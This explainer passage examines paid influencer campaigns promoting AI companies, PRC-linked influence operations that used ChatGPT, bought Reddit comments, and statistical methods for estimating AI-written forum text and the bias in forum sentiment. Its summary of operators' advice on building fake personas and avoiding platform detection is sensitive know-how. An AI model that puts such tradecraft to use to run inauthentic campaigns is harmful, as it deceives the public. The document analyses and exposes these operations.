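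Philip Dowdell's outside investigation for Model Republic, *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, concludes that Urban Legend, an influencer marketing company, has likely paid more than 80 influencers on X to promote articles about AI. The campaigns ran for more than a year, and most of the posts didn't mention a sponsor.

Dowdell started with the links. An influencer's shortened link usually passed through a second address, mycreator.studio, before reaching the article. That address included a code identifying the influencer and the campaign, so that somebody could count the clicks each influencer brought in. More than 8,000 posts used mycreator.studio, and most of those posts were about subjects other than AI.

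Two pieces of evidence connected the address to Urban Legend. Many of the links that passed through it led to pages whose URLs listed "urban_legend" as the source of the visitor, and none of the URLs listed another source without also listing Urban Legend. An influencer who had told WIRED in 2022 about working with the company also used links that passed through the address.

The evidence of payment is less direct. An archived copy of Urban Legend's web application from December 2023 included contract terms that promised influencers fees for "Conversions", such as a click, a sign-up or a donation. One influencer who had shared more than 100 of the links also posted an invitation to become a paid influencer, with a referral link to Urban Legend. General terms from 2023 can't prove that everyone who shared a tracked link in 2026 was paid, so Dowdell writes "likely". Urban Legend declined to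 comment.

Identifying the clients is harder. Dowdell found at least two dozen AI-related campaigns. One post disclosed that it was an ad and mentioned Build American AI, but that disclosure covers only that post. Other campaigns promoted articles by an adviser to Innovation Council Action, a political group linked to Sacks. Some campaigns helped Nvidia by promoting chip sales to China, the company's letter on open-weight AI models and an interview with Huang. The main evidence linking these campaigns to Nvidia is that it benefited from them.

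Who benefits from a comment is an especially poor guide to who is behind it here, because Urban Legend's clients sometimes want conflicting things. The most common themes included attacks on OpenAI and Anthropic for being "woke", although OpenAI's president helps fund the network that includes Build American AI. Three of the promoted articles took a cautious view of AI. That mixture is hard to explain if there was only one sponsor.

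Some of the articles themselves may have been bought. Trending Politics, a news site, filed four of the five pieces it contributed to the campaigns under "Sponsored" or "Sponsored Plus". Upward News, which sells advertisements written like editorials, published an unsigned article praising Nvidia's sales to China, and the first Urban Legend link to it appeared within two and a half hours. Someone probably knew about the article in advance, because although an influencer could have found it that quickly, this was the agency's own tracking link.

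Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Influencers were paid to back Donald Trump's Nvidia AI chip export* that the influencers had a combined reach of 14 million followers. Adding up follower counts overstates the audience, because some people follow several of the influencers and few see every post. The article relays Model Republic's investigation, so it doesn't independently confirm that anyone paid them.

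### Chinese accounts and the attack on ChatGPT

States have also planted comments about AI. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, that the company banned. Users of the first group wrote prompts in simplified Chinese, asking for comments that sounded like Americans complaining that data centres were raising household electricity bills. X accounts that were probably fake posted the comments with links to real news stories.

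OpenAI had evidence that no outsider could have collected, because the operators asked ChatGPT to edit their work reports. One report explained how to build believable personas on Facebook, keep backup accounts and separate the accounts' activity so that the platform wouldn't notice they were coordinated. Based on such material, OpenAI judged that the operators were probably employees of a private Chinese technology company working for provincial governments.

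The same report advised staff to build up accounts with lifestyle and current-affairs posts, so a fake account does not always post about topics that somebody has paid for. Some of the Nvidia network's posts could be filler of this kind, though more than 100 replies to one export-control specialist are hard to explain that way.

The people behind the second group generated cartoons and comments criticising American tariffs and technology policy. One user called the accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform. OpenAI thought these users were probably serving the Chinese Communist Party's interests, but couldn't establish which institution they belonged to.

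Beginning in late 2025, a related set of X accounts posted variations of a story in which someone had exposed their ChatGPT data and damaged their lives. OpenAI calls the allegations entirely false. These accounts hadn't posted text written by OpenAI's models, so the company had to rely on their public behaviour to link them to the tariff campaign. They repeatedly reposted and interacted with accounts from that campaign, and accounts from both sets quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours. The accounts that quoted it were all new, with few or no followers, and X seems to have suspended them independently.

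That is reasonable evidence of coordination, and OpenAI calls the connection only likely. Its argument about motive is weaker. OpenAI notes that China had just made AI a strategic priority, and that fake accounts had earlier attacked Western mining companies when rare earths were a priority. This makes a state campaign plausible, but many others might want to harm OpenAI. OpenAI was also investigating an accusation against itself, and readers have to rely on its claim that the data was safe.

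OpenAI found that most of the campaigns' posts drew little or no response, and that no account with a large genuine following repeated the ChatGPT claims. It placed the activity in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale, which researchers use to rate how far an influence operation spreads.

X announced that it had found a much larger network, a farm of about 200,000 suspected Chinese bot accounts, some of which posted material against data centres, according to Washington Free Beacon's *Chinese Fake Accounts Push Anti-Data Center Drive*. That figure covers the whole farm, not just the accounts that took part in the campaign. X is also an AI company, so it too has an interest in how the public sees data centres.

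Neither finding implies that opposition to data centres is mostly foreign or fake. OpenAI acknowledges that the operators exploited existing concerns. In June 2026, 86% of voters in Monterey Park, California, approved a permanent ban on data centres in the city, according to Tech Oversight Project. A planted comment can link to an accurate article and make a fair point, so identifying its sponsor doesn't refute it.

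### Buying comments on Reddit

Sellers of Reddit comments charge far less than influencers do. At the prices Vijeh found, the $5,000 offered for one TikTok video would buy about 700 comments from REDCmts. The influencer brings an audience and a recognisable face, while the comments give the appearance of many independent customers.

Brand mentions bought in fixed numbers would be harder to trace than Urban Legend's campaigns. Dowdell could follow those campaigns because the company paid by results and needed a tracked link to count them. Someone who buys a set number of mentions needs no link, and the payment record stays with the buyer and the seller. An investigator looking at praise for a coding tool on r/ClaudeCode would probably have to get that record, find a participant willing to talk, or catch the seller reusing accounts for other clients.

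In 2026 the moderators of r/biohackers banned new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. They had accused sellers of spamming the subreddit to influence chatbots. In their announcement, they called this practice "AEO" (answer engine optimisation) and also cited a surge of interest in peptides and a flood of AI use on the forum, 404 Media reported.

The three causes are difficult to separate, because a newcomer excited about peptides, a user who has a chatbot tidy up a post and a seller in disguise can all write similar praise. The moderators' judgement deserves some weight, but less than a contract or an admission would. They didn't need to identify sponsors to impose their ban, since it barred everyone from starting discussions of those products, including people with no connection to a seller.

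## Estimating how much of a forum is written by AI

The r/biohackers moderators complained of a flood of AI use, and Hacker News users often complain that AI has taken over their site. Such complaints can mean that too many posts are about AI or that AI writes too many of the posts, and a forum can have one problem without the other.

### Posts about AI

*How much of Hacker News is AI?* (beekthos, 2026) counts new submissions to Hacker News with "AI" as a separate word in the title, so "AI-powered" qualifies and "OpenAI" doesn't. These made up 14.4% of submissions in 2026 up to August, compared with 10.9% in 2025 and 0.8% in January 2022. A wider list of terms that adds "LLM", "GPT" and the names of models and companies gives 21.9% for 2026 and 16.1% for 2025. Several readers had expected a count of posts written by AI, and beekthos agreed that "related to AI" would have been clearer.

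Submissions with an AI term in the title don't seem to have crowded out others. According to beekthos, the site now receives only about 1.3 times as many submissions as in late 2022. If 21.9% of them have an AI term in the title, the other 78.1% are roughly as many posts as the whole site received then.

The front page has limited space, so AI stories displace others there. In February 2026, lcamtuf found only three days when the top five stories included no news about language models. If AI stories were spread at random across the top-five places, they would have to fill about 36% of them to leave only three days without one. That is well above their share of new submissions, which suggests that voters favour them, although lcamtuf and beekthos define an AI story differently.

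The blogger lcamtuf also used Pangram to identify AI-written stories, then reviewed every story it flagged. The flags seemed right, though lcamtuf thought Pangram had missed a couple. This check is less convincing because lcamtuf knew which stories had been flagged, and people find signs of AI more easily when they expect them. The test also covered only articles that Hacker News users had linked to, so it can't show how many of the comments AI wrote. One of beekthos's readers estimated that running a month of linked articles, about 2,000, through Pangram would cost $200 or $2,000.

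### Correcting for a detector's mistakes

A detector flags some human comments and misses some AI-written ones, so the share it flags isn't the share that AI wrote. Call the flagged share q. As before, b is the true share of AI-written comments, t is the true positive rate and f is the false positive rate. The flagged comments consist of the AI-written ones that the detector catches and the human ones that it gets wrong:

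q = bt + (1 − b)f

Solving for b gives the correction:

b = (q − f) / (t − f)

Suppose a detector flags 4.4% of comments and catches 80% of the AI-written ones. If it wrongly flags 1% of human comments, the true share of AI-written comments is (4.4 − 1) / (80 − 1), or 4.3%. If it wrongly flags 4%, the true share is (4.4 − 4) / (80 − 4), or 0.5%. A false positive rate of 5% would give a negative share, so the assumed error rates can't be right for that forum.

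| True positive rate | True share if the false positive rate is 0.01% | If it is 1% | If it is 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4.6% | 3.6% | 0.4% |
| 80% | 5.5% | 4.3% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 8.8% | 6.9% | 0.9% |

Pangram reported that its detector flagged 4.4% of about 368,000 Reddit posts and replies as AI-written. With a random sample that large, chance alone would shift the flagged share by less than 0.1 percentage points. The detector's error rates matter far more, and scanning more posts wouldn't reduce the uncertainty they add. Pangram claims a false positive rate of 0.01%, but small independent tests can't rule out 1.5%. If the detector catches 80% of AI text, the true share is 5.5% at the lower rate and 3.7% at the higher one.

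Researchers can estimate a detector's false positive rate by running it on text from the same source written before ChatGPT, as Pew Research Center did with web pages. Open Pangram flagged .com pages at a steady rate of about 1% until mid-2022 and flagged 9.35% in early 2026, so false positives can't explain most of the later flags. On .edu pages, it flagged 0.34% to 0.64% before ChatGPT and 1.03% in early 2026, so about half of the later flags could be mistakes.

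The two Pangram detectors that Pew Research Center compared gave reasonably similar overall percentages, because some of their disagreements about individual pages cancelled out.

### What the Reddit studies found

Pangram collected its figures through a browser extension that scans posts as people scroll past them. Users who agreed to share their results supplied 1,002,627 posts from five platforms, according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site. Reddit had the lowest AI share of the five. Replies made up 72% of the Reddit items. Pangram classified 98.1% of these replies as human-written and 11.6% of top-level posts, the ones that start a thread, as AI-written.

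Pangram flagged 1.9% of replies. Again assuming that it catches 80% of AI text, the true share could be 2.4% if Pangram's own false positive rate is right, or 0.5% at the pessimistic rate of 1.5%. For top-level posts, the same correction gives a range of 12.9% to 14.5%. These ranges therefore support the conclusion that AI writes a larger share of posts than of replies much more strongly than they support any one estimate for replies.

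Longer texts were also more likely to be AI-written. The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop* (2026) reports that 3% of Reddit texts of 50 to 250 words were AI-written in April to June 2026, compared with 13% of longer ones. After Pangram allowed for length, top-level posts were still 5.25 times as likely as replies to be AI-written.

Pangram sells AI detection, so alarming figures help its business. That is a reason to be wary of its headline figure that AI writes 41% of long LinkedIn posts, but less of a reason to doubt its finding that people write almost all Reddit replies. 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests* discloses that Pangram used to advertise on the site. Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, told 404 Media that the figures are probably a "lower bound", because people who install an AI detector are more likely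 to block or mute accounts that post AI text. But these people may also spend more time than others in communities about AI, which could make the figures too high. Pangram counted each post once, so a post that one user saw had the same weight as one that hundreds saw.

Pangram excluded texts under 50 words, which rules out most Reddit replies. In Ibrahim and Zaki's sample from 2024 and 2025, only 27% of comments in hobby communities and 44% in advice communities were at least 200 characters long, or roughly 35 words. The excluded replies probably contain less AI text, since few people would ask a chatbot to write a one-line reply, but this can't be confirmed from Pangram's data.

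La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) did a larger study of earlier years, *Machines in the Crowd*. They collected 38.1 million comments from 51 popular subreddits between January 2022 and December 2024. Discarding comments shorter than 250 tokens (about 190 words) left 9.0 million. They ran Fast-DetectGPT on these and treated a comment as AI-written only if the estimated probability was at least 99%.

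The study found little AI text overall, but much more in some communities than in others. The highest monthly shares were 8.46% in r/teenagers, 7.69% in r/malefashionadvice and 6.33% in r/askscience. In r/politics the share never exceeded 1.28%, and forums on sensitive subjects, such as r/SuicideWatch, had very little. A small fraction of users often posted much of the AI text.

Those peaks are the highest values among as many as 1,836 combinations of subreddit and month, so chance has probably inflated some of them, especially in subreddits with few long comments. La Cava and colleagues describe AI use in r/teenagers as high throughout the study and conclude that teenagers were early adopters. But the study began eleven months before ChatGPT's release, when few people were posting text from language models. Flags from those months are more likely to be false positives, and if there were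 many such flags, some of the later ones are probably false positives too.

The strict cut-off, which flags only texts the detector rates at least 99% likely to be AI-written, keeps false positives down but misses a lot of AI text. If the detector caught 30% of AI-written comments and never flagged a human one, a measured share of 2% would mean a true share of 6.7%. The researchers call their estimate very conservative, and it is best read as a record of where AI text first appeared, not of how much there is now.

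Ibrahim and Zaki sampled posts and comments from advice communities such as r/legaladvice and r/techsupport and from hobby communities such as r/knitting. They compared the average AI-detector scores for January 2021 to November 2022 with those for January 2024 to November 2025. This avoids the problem of false positives because they don't label any text as AI-written. If the detector scores one community's writers too high, it does so in both periods, so subtracting one period's average from the other's removes the error. Subtracting the change in hobby communities also removes anything that affected all of Reddit.

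Across 274,411 posts, the average score in advice communities rose by 0.053 relative to hobby communities. To convert this into a share of posts, the researchers divided it by the gap between the average scores of human posts and of their matching AI-written ones. For GPT-4o the gap was 2.48, so the rise would mean that AI's share had grown by 2.1 percentage points more in advice communities. For GLM-5.2 the gap was 1.56, which gives 3.4 points. Across 223,775 comments, they found no extra growth in advice communities. With Binoculars, the better of their two detectors for comments, and calibration on GPT-4o, the estimated growth in AI's share was half a point lower than in hobby communities, with a margin of error of about 2.6 points.

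The method measures only the difference between the two kinds of community, so it can't detect growth they share. If AI wrote 10% of comments on both r/legaladvice and r/knitting, the result would be zero. Average post scores fell in every group between the two periods, so something besides AI use must also affect them. The comment result also misses text from models that neither detector reliably recognises, such as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3. Ibrahim and Zaki describe the detector figures as limits and consistency checks, not as estimates of how much AI text Reddit contains.

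### New accounts on Hacker News

The best-known figures for Hacker News comments are still marginalia.nu's from February 2026. Em dashes, arrows or similar symbols appeared in 17.47% of comments by new accounts and 1.83% of comments in general, or about 122 and 13 comments in samples of about 700 each.

The correction also works here if the symbols are treated as a crude detector. Suppose that people with new accounts type like everybody else, so that 1.83% of their comments contain a symbol. If all the remaining comments from new accounts contained one, they would make up (17.47 − 1.83) / (100 − 1.83), or about 16%, of the total. If only half of them did, the share would be about 32%. So if the assumption holds, at least about 16% of new accounts' comments were not written by people who type like the rest of the site.

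With samples of this size, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 12% to 20%. The real uncertainty is larger, because both this calculation and marginalia.nu's treat each comment as independent, and one busy account can write many of the comments in a sample.

The estimate's weak point is its assumption that new users type like the rest. The general rate looks reasonable, since it covers several symbols and Symbiote found em dashes alone in 1.4% of the 2025 comments. Some comments in the general sample were presumably AI-written, so the human rate may be lower, but using 0.9%, the em-dash rate for 2022, would only raise the 16% estimate to about 17%.

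Newcomers might still differ from established users, for example by relying more on phones and word processors that insert dashes automatically. Some established users have also changed their habits. dns_snek ranked users by how much more often they used em dashes after ChatGPT's release. Those ranked fifth to fifteenth had gone from using them in 0% or 1% of their comments to between 6% and 10%. One used an em dash in none of 2,128 earlier comments and in 74 of 791 later ones. It isn't clear from the data whether these people changed their style, their keyboard or their use of AI. But even if every human newcomer used symbols in 10% of comments, as the most changed of these users did, at least 8% of new-account comments would remain unexplained.

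Subject matter explains very little of the difference in symbol use. New accounts mentioned AI in 18.67% of their comments, against 11.8% in the general sample, and people describing AI tools might use more arrows. But even if every comment with a symbol in the general sample had been about AI, only 15.5% of that sample's comments about AI would have contained one. If new accounts had followed the same pattern, about 2.9% of their comments would have contained a symbol, but 17.47% did. Em dashes don't explain the whole difference either, since new accounts were still about six times as likely to use the other symbols.

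So AI probably wrote or edited a substantial share of new-account comments that February. It is less clear how many came from bot accounts, because a chatbot may also add the dashes when it translates or tidies a newcomer's comment. Some accounts posted strings of random characters or a single long number, which is better evidence of automation. marginalia.nu took these for malfunctioning bots.

The 16% also can't be applied to the whole site. If new accounts wrote one comment in 20, their AI-written comments would be only 0.8% of the total. The symbols suggest a similarly low minimum for the site overall. Assuming 0.9% of human comments contain one, the general rate of 1.83% implies an AI share of about 1% if every AI-written comment does, 2% if half do and 10% if a tenth do. This method can't set an upper limit because the dashes are easy to remove.

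These shares can serve as base rates for the made-up reader who suspects 60% of AI-written comments and 30% of human ones. If 16% of comments by new accounts are AI-written, 28% of that reader's suspicions about them are correct. If 2% of Reddit replies are AI-written, the figure for those replies is only 4%.

### Why the estimates differ

| Source | What it covers | Period | Shortest text | Result |
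|---|---|---|---|---|
| La Cava and colleagues | Comments in 51 popular subreddits | 2022–2024 | 250 tokens | Little AI text overall, up to 8.46% in one subreddit in one month |
| Ibrahim and Zaki | Posts and comments in advice and hobby subreddits | 2021–2022 and 2024–2025 | 200 characters | AI share of posts grew 2 to 3 points more in advice communities, with no extra growth for comments |
| Pangram, as reported by PPC Land | Reddit items that extension users saw | April–June 2026 | 50 words | 11.6% of top-level posts, 1.9% of replies |
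| marginalia.nu | Comments by new Hacker News accounts | February 2026 | None stated | At least about 16%, if new users type like the rest |

The figures in the table measure different things, and text length alone can produce a large difference between them. At Pangram's rates of 3% for shorter Reddit texts and 13% for longer ones, a forum where a tenth of the texts are long would have an AI share of 4%, and one where half are long would have 8%, even if people used AI the same way on both. Detectors also catch a larger share of AI writing in longer texts. If Pangram caught half of the shorter AI texts and 95% of the longer ones, and made no false accusations, the true rates would be 6% and 13.7%, so part of the gap between 3% and 13% would come from the detector. Columbia Journalism Review cites a University of Chicago study that found almost no errors by Pangram on medium-length and long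 passages, which is reassuring about the 13% rate but not the 3%.

The share of AI text also varies by subject. La Cava and colleagues found the least in communities devoted to argument, and suggest that people there want to express their own opinions. They found more where people ask factual questions, which a chatbot can easily answer. An average across Reddit is therefore a poor estimate for any particular subreddit.

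The studies also weight communities differently. Ibrahim and Zaki took up to 100 posts and 100 comments a month from each community, and gave a small subreddit as much influence on the result as a huge one. Pangram's sample depends on where its users browse. A few heavy users can produce much of a subreddit's AI text, so a small sample may find a lot or almost none, depending on whether it includes them.

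Deleted posts are missing from most archives. If AI writes 10% of a forum's comments, and moderators remove half of those and 2% of the human ones, only 5.4% of the remaining comments are AI-written. That figure is right for someone reading an old thread, but it understates how much AI text people posted and how much the first readers saw. Ibrahim and Zaki left out deleted and removed items, so their study would understate the growth of AI text if moderators became better at removing it.

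An old detector can make AI text appear to decline when it is increasing. If AI's share of comments rose from 5% to 10% while the detector's true positive rate on newer models fell from 60% to 20%, the flagged share would drop from 3% to 2%. The 2019 detector that Chambers and Kelley used flagged 1.7% of all the Reddit posts they studied, but it was built for GPT-2, so this figure can't show how many were AI-written.

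### Threads about AI products

None of these studies measures how much of the discussion of AI products is AI-written. Ibrahim and Zaki's list includes r/learnpython and r/AskProgramming, but they admitted only communities founded by the end of 2017, which excludes any subreddit created for ChatGPT or Claude Code. La Cava and colleagues group their subreddits by social function, such as support or chit-chat, and Pangram's figures cover Reddit as a whole. The share of AI-written comments in discussions of AI products could be higher or lower than these general averages. People who enjoy AI tools may use them to write comments, but they may also be better at recognising AI text and quicker to complain about it.

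The Hacker News count comes closest, because it recorded both symbols and mentions of AI. But marginalia.nu reports the two separately, so the published percentages don't show whether the comments with symbols were the ones about AI. Anyone with the original comments could find out by counting how many had only symbols, only a mention of AI, both or neither.

A proper study would take comments from threads about AI products and from other threads in the same weeks, run one detector on both, and compare comments of similar length. Measuring false positives would be the hardest part, because there are no threads about Claude Code from before ChatGPT, when few comments were AI-written. The nearest substitute would be old threads about code editors or earlier programming assistants, but any difference in how people write about those tools and Claude Code would add to the error.

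## What a forum's comments and votes say about public opinion of AI

Nobody has measured how many comments about AI products are planted, but a reader can calculate how much a given number of them could distort a discussion. Other distortions may matter more, by the same arithmetic.

### How far fake comments can move a result

Call a comment fake if it doesn't express the view of a real user. Suppose that a share p of the comments in a thread are positive and a share f are fake. Out of N comments, (1 − f)N are genuine. The reader can count the pN positive comments, but can't tell how many of them are fake. If every fake comment is positive, pN − fN of the positive comments are genuine. If every fake comment is negative, all pN are. Dividing by the number of genuine comments gives the two limits:

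(p − f) / (1 − f) ≤ genuine positive share ≤ p / (1 − f)

If 60% of comments are positive and 10% are fake, the genuine positive share lies between 50/90 and 60/90, or 56% and 67%.

| Fake share of a thread that is 60% positive | Lowest genuine positive share | Highest genuine positive share |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 59% | 61% |
| 5% | 58% | 63% |
| 10% | 56% | 67% |
| 20% | 50% | 75% |
| 40% | 33% | 100% |

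The gap between the limits is f / (1 − f) for any p, unless one of the limits reaches 0% or 100%. Knowing roughly which side the fakes are on can narrow it. If four-fifths of the 10% that are fake are positive, the genuine share is (60 − 8) / 90, or about 58%.

If a share p of a thread's comments are positive and a share f are fake, fakes can't have created the positive majority as long as f is less than 2p − 1. To create the majority in a thread that is 60% positive, fakes would have to make up at least 20% of the comments. In a thread that is 52% positive, 4% would be enough, so a narrow majority in a forum thread is very weak evidence of what real commenters think.

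The estimates of AI-written text in the previous section aren't estimates of f, because sincere commenters sometimes use AI to write and paid commenters may not. The limits also apply only to the balance of positive and negative comments, and a handful of accounts can start a rumour without changing that balance.

### The cost of discarding honest comments

A reader who tries to discount fake comments can bias their estimate of opinion as much as the fakes would. Suppose a thread contains 60 positive and 40 negative comments, all honest, and the reader dislikes the product. If the reader dismisses 30% of the positive comments as bots but only 10% of the negative ones, 42 positive and 36 negative comments remain, and a thread that was 60% positive now looks 54% positive.

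The method is still inaccurate when some of the comments really are planted. Suppose 50 honest comments are positive, 40 are negative and 10 more positive ones are planted. The honest share is 50/90, or 56%, and the unfiltered thread shows 60%. If the reader catches six of the ten planted comments but makes the same mistakes as before with the honest ones, 39 positive and 36 negative comments remain, or 52% positive. The reader's estimate is now 3.6 points too low instead of 4.4 points too high, which is only slightly more accurate, though the reader probably feels much better informed.

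Wrong guesses about which comments are fake usually cause bias, because people find it easier to believe that an opponent is a fraud. Under the Hacker News moderator's idea of a "shill threshold", described earlier, each side would discard mostly the other's comments. Two readers who each removed the supposed bots from the same honest thread could then disagree more than before. It is better to choose a rule that doesn't depend on opinion, such as ignoring every account less than a month old, and then check whether the result changes much.

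### Who chooses to comment

Self-selection is a separate problem from fakery, and it can easily be larger. Suppose that a share u of a product's users like it, and that those users are r times as likely to comment as the rest. The positive share of the comments is then

p = ru / (ru + 1 − u)

and solving for u gives

u = p / (p + r(1 − p))

If 60% of comments are positive and satisfied users are twice as likely to comment as dissatisfied ones, 43% of users like the product. If satisfied users are half as likely to comment, 75% do. This range is about three times as wide as the range when 10% of comments were fake. If 43% of honest commenters liked a product, planted positive comments would have to make up 30% of the thread to raise the positive share to 60%.

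Outsiders don't know r for any AI product. A company could estimate it by surveying a random sample of its customers and asking whether they have ever posted about the product. Without such a survey, the best evidence is who uses the forums and what they write about.

*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) covers 137,154 posts from the subreddit's first three years. About 89,000 people wrote them, while ChatGPT's user base was approaching a billion, so roughly one user in 10,000 wrote a post in the study. Reddit's users are also disproportionately young, male, white and educated, according to research the paper cites.

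The study treats each post as a sign of what somebody thought was "worth posting about" at the time. Earlier research links posting to novelty and strong emotion, and the subreddit fits that pattern. Posts about using ChatGPT for programming became less common over the three years, probably because this use had become routine or because programmers had moved to specialised forums. Among requests for help, the share asking how to use ChatGPT or wanting guidance fell from 61% in January 2023 to 26% in November 2025, while the share complaining that it wasn't working as expected rose from 17% to 32%. The simplest explanation is that people had learned what to expect from ChatGPT, though the change could also be read as evidence that it was getting worse.

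Suppose a product has 10,000 users, of whom 2,000 are delighted, 6,000 are content and 2,000 are angry. If 2% of the delighted users, 0.2% of the content ones and 3% of the angry ones post about it on a forum, the forum receives 40 delighted posts, 12 content ones and 60 angry ones. More than half of the posts are angry, although only a fifth of the users are, and the content users, who are 60% of the total, write about 11% of the posts.

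A few people may also write most of the comments. Pew Research Center found in 2019 that the most active tenth of American adults on Twitter wrote 80% of the tweets. Suppose 100 people comment on a coding tool. Ten write six comments each, and eight of them like the tool. The other 90 write one comment each, and 36 like it. Then 84 of the 150 comments are positive, or 56%, but only 44% of the commenters like the tool. Counting each person once removes this distortion, but it still leaves out people who didn't comment.

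The way someone searches a forum also affects which opinions they find. For *An Endless Stream of AI Slop*, Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026) searched Reddit and Hacker News for "ai slop" and analysed 1,154 posts by developers, who complained about unreviewable code, loss of skills and managers who impose AI tools. They excluded one thread because it was about using AI successfully. This is a sensible way to study critics' objections, but it can't show how many developers share them.

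Other collections lean towards enthusiasts. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, drew on engineering blogs and Reddit threads, and warn that these sources over-represent vocal early adopters and contain advocacy by vendors. *Social Media Reactions to Open Source Promotions* (2025) reports that most comments in Hacker News discussions of newly announced AI projects were neutral, and that positive ones outnumbered negative ones. An analyst could therefore find that developers resent AI or that they rather like it, depending on which threads the analyst collected.

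### What sentiment in AI subreddits shows

The largest of these studies, *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026), draws on 668,063 posts from 20 subreddits between October 2022 and December 2025. A language model labelled the tone of the posts that mentioned a single AI product or company, rating 38% negative, 20% positive and 42% neutral. Its labels agreed well with people's labels on a sample of 150 posts (an F1 score of 0.82).

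Those posts contained less praise than one might expect, given that most came from subreddits for people interested in AI. Self-selection explains this at least as well as unhappiness does, because people have little reason to start a thread when a chatbot works as usual. The overall figure also mostly reflects opinion of one company, since 68% of all the posts came from subreddits about OpenAI and its products.

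Changes in the shares of positive and negative posts are more informative than the shares at any one time, as long as people's reasons for posting stay roughly constant. Negative posts about OpenAI rose from 27% in late 2022 to 46% in late 2025. Positive posts about Anthropic rose from roughly 20% to 35% between late 2023 and late 2025, and negative ones fell from 49% to 27%. Rahimzadeh and colleagues associate Anthropic's gains with Claude Code and one of OpenAI's slumps with the forced switch to GPT-5.

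The bounds can help show whether planted praise, which Altman suspected in the case of Codex, might explain Anthropic's improvement. Fake positive posts would have to make up 19% of all posts about Anthropic to raise the positive share from 20% to 35% on their own. Even then, only 33% of the genuine posts would be negative, down from 49%, so even a very large campaign of praise can't account for the whole change. A change in who was posting could account for it, because programmers who adopted Claude Code in 2025 may have joined the discussion with a good opinion of it, without any earlier critic changing their mind.

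### Forums, developers and the public

A representative poll avoids self-selection by choosing its respondents, usually at random. In September 2026 the polling centre AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 American adults from a panel recruited this way. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, 8% too slowly, and a quarter at about the right pace. The margin of sampling error was 2.9 percentage points. A random sample of several hundred thousand posts would have a far smaller margin, but it would measure only the opinions of people who post.

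*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five American surveys that used random samples, since the wording of a single question can shift its result. All five found more people negative about AI than positive. In Pew's survey, 52% of respondents were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose a middle answer. In 2021 the concerned outnumbered the excited by about two to one, but the question then referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs", so part of the change could come from the new wording.

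Programmers, who write much of the discussion of coding tools, are a different population. In the *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 62% of respondents were favourable towards using AI tools in their work and 21.5% were unfavourable. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 71% of daily AI users were favourable. If seven in ten respondents were daily users, about 41% of the others would be favourable.

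This survey's respondents are also self-selected. Our World in Data notes that frequent users of Stack Overflow are more likely to see it, and only 14,428 of the 30,903 people who responded answered the question about attitudes. The headline figure of 87% who have some trust in AI output includes the 48% who trust the output when they can easily verify it, an answer that a thorough sceptic could give.

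| Source | Whose views | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahimzadeh and colleagues | People who start threads in 20 AI subreddits | Tone towards the AI product or company mentioned | 20% positive, 42% neutral, 38% negative |
| Stack Overflow | Programmers who answered the survey | Attitude to using AI tools at work | 62% favourable, 21.5% unfavourable |
| Pew, as reported by Roser | American adults | Feeling about more use of AI in daily life | 9% more excited, 37% equally both, 52% more concerned |
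| Quinnipiac, as reported by Roser | American adults | Whether AI will do more good or harm | 34% good, 55% harm |
| Labow | American adults | Pace of AI development | 8% too slow, 64% too fast |

These results are consistent with one another. A programmer may like a coding agent, tell Pew that AI is more worrying than exciting, and post angrily on Reddit on the day a favourite model disappears. Most Americans have never had a reason to consider whether Claude Code is better than Codex, so the polls offer little evidence on that question. The Reddit figures are little evidence of whether voters want AI regulated.

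According to the polls, forums in the United States aren't more negative about AI than the public is. This weakens the common claim that online hostility to AI comes from a loud minority while everyone else quietly uses it. *Dream machine* (2026) makes this claim and cites a survey in which 55% of people across 26 countries saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products. The claim may hold in other countries. Widespread use isn't evidence of approval, though, because people also use things that worry them.

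A forum can be better than a poll for finding problems that pollsters haven't thought to ask about. Dai and colleagues found that subreddit posts about emotional attachment to ChatGPT, or about using it for mental health support, began to rise soon after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Their monitoring method would have detected the growth by that October, months before OpenAI publicly acknowledged the effect. In OpenAI's own usage report, companionship and social or emotional matters accounted for only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages. So the subreddit would have given a useful early warning of the problem, but a poor estimate of how many people it affected.

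### What votes measure

Votes let people who don't comment register an opinion, but a comment's score depends on how many people saw it as well as on how many liked it. Suppose two comments would each get an upvote from one reader in 20. If 1,000 people read the one at the top of the thread and 100 read the one near the bottom, the first will get 50 votes and the second 5. The ranking then keeps the first one at the top, where it gets more votes.

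Seeing other people's votes may also change how someone votes. In a randomised experiment published in *Science* in 2013, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor took about 100,000 new comments on a social news site and gave some a single upvote, gave others a single downvote and left the rest alone. The first person to see an artificially upvoted comment was 32% more likely to upvote it than a comment in the untouched group, and its final score was 25% higher on average. Later voters largely corrected the artificial downvotes. The researchers found that the artificial upvotes had an effect in subjects such as politics and business but detected none in information technology, so the effect may be weaker in discussions of AI tools.

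Maria Glenski and Tim Weninger ran similar experiments on Reddit and reported them in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2017). One early upvote raised a post's final score by 11% on average but had no such effect on comments. An early downvote reduced the final score of comments by 37%. The two teams' results therefore differ on whether upvotes or downvotes matter more. Hacker News shows a comment's score only to its author, which removes one cue, though readers can still infer a good deal from the order of the comments.

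The Reddit result suggests that a company planting comments could do better by burying critical comments early than by promoting favorable ones. It also means that 300 votes aren't 300 independent opinions. Some voters agree with the comment, others follow earlier votes, and a few vote without reading, like the reader who upvoted the "coding at 60" post for its title.

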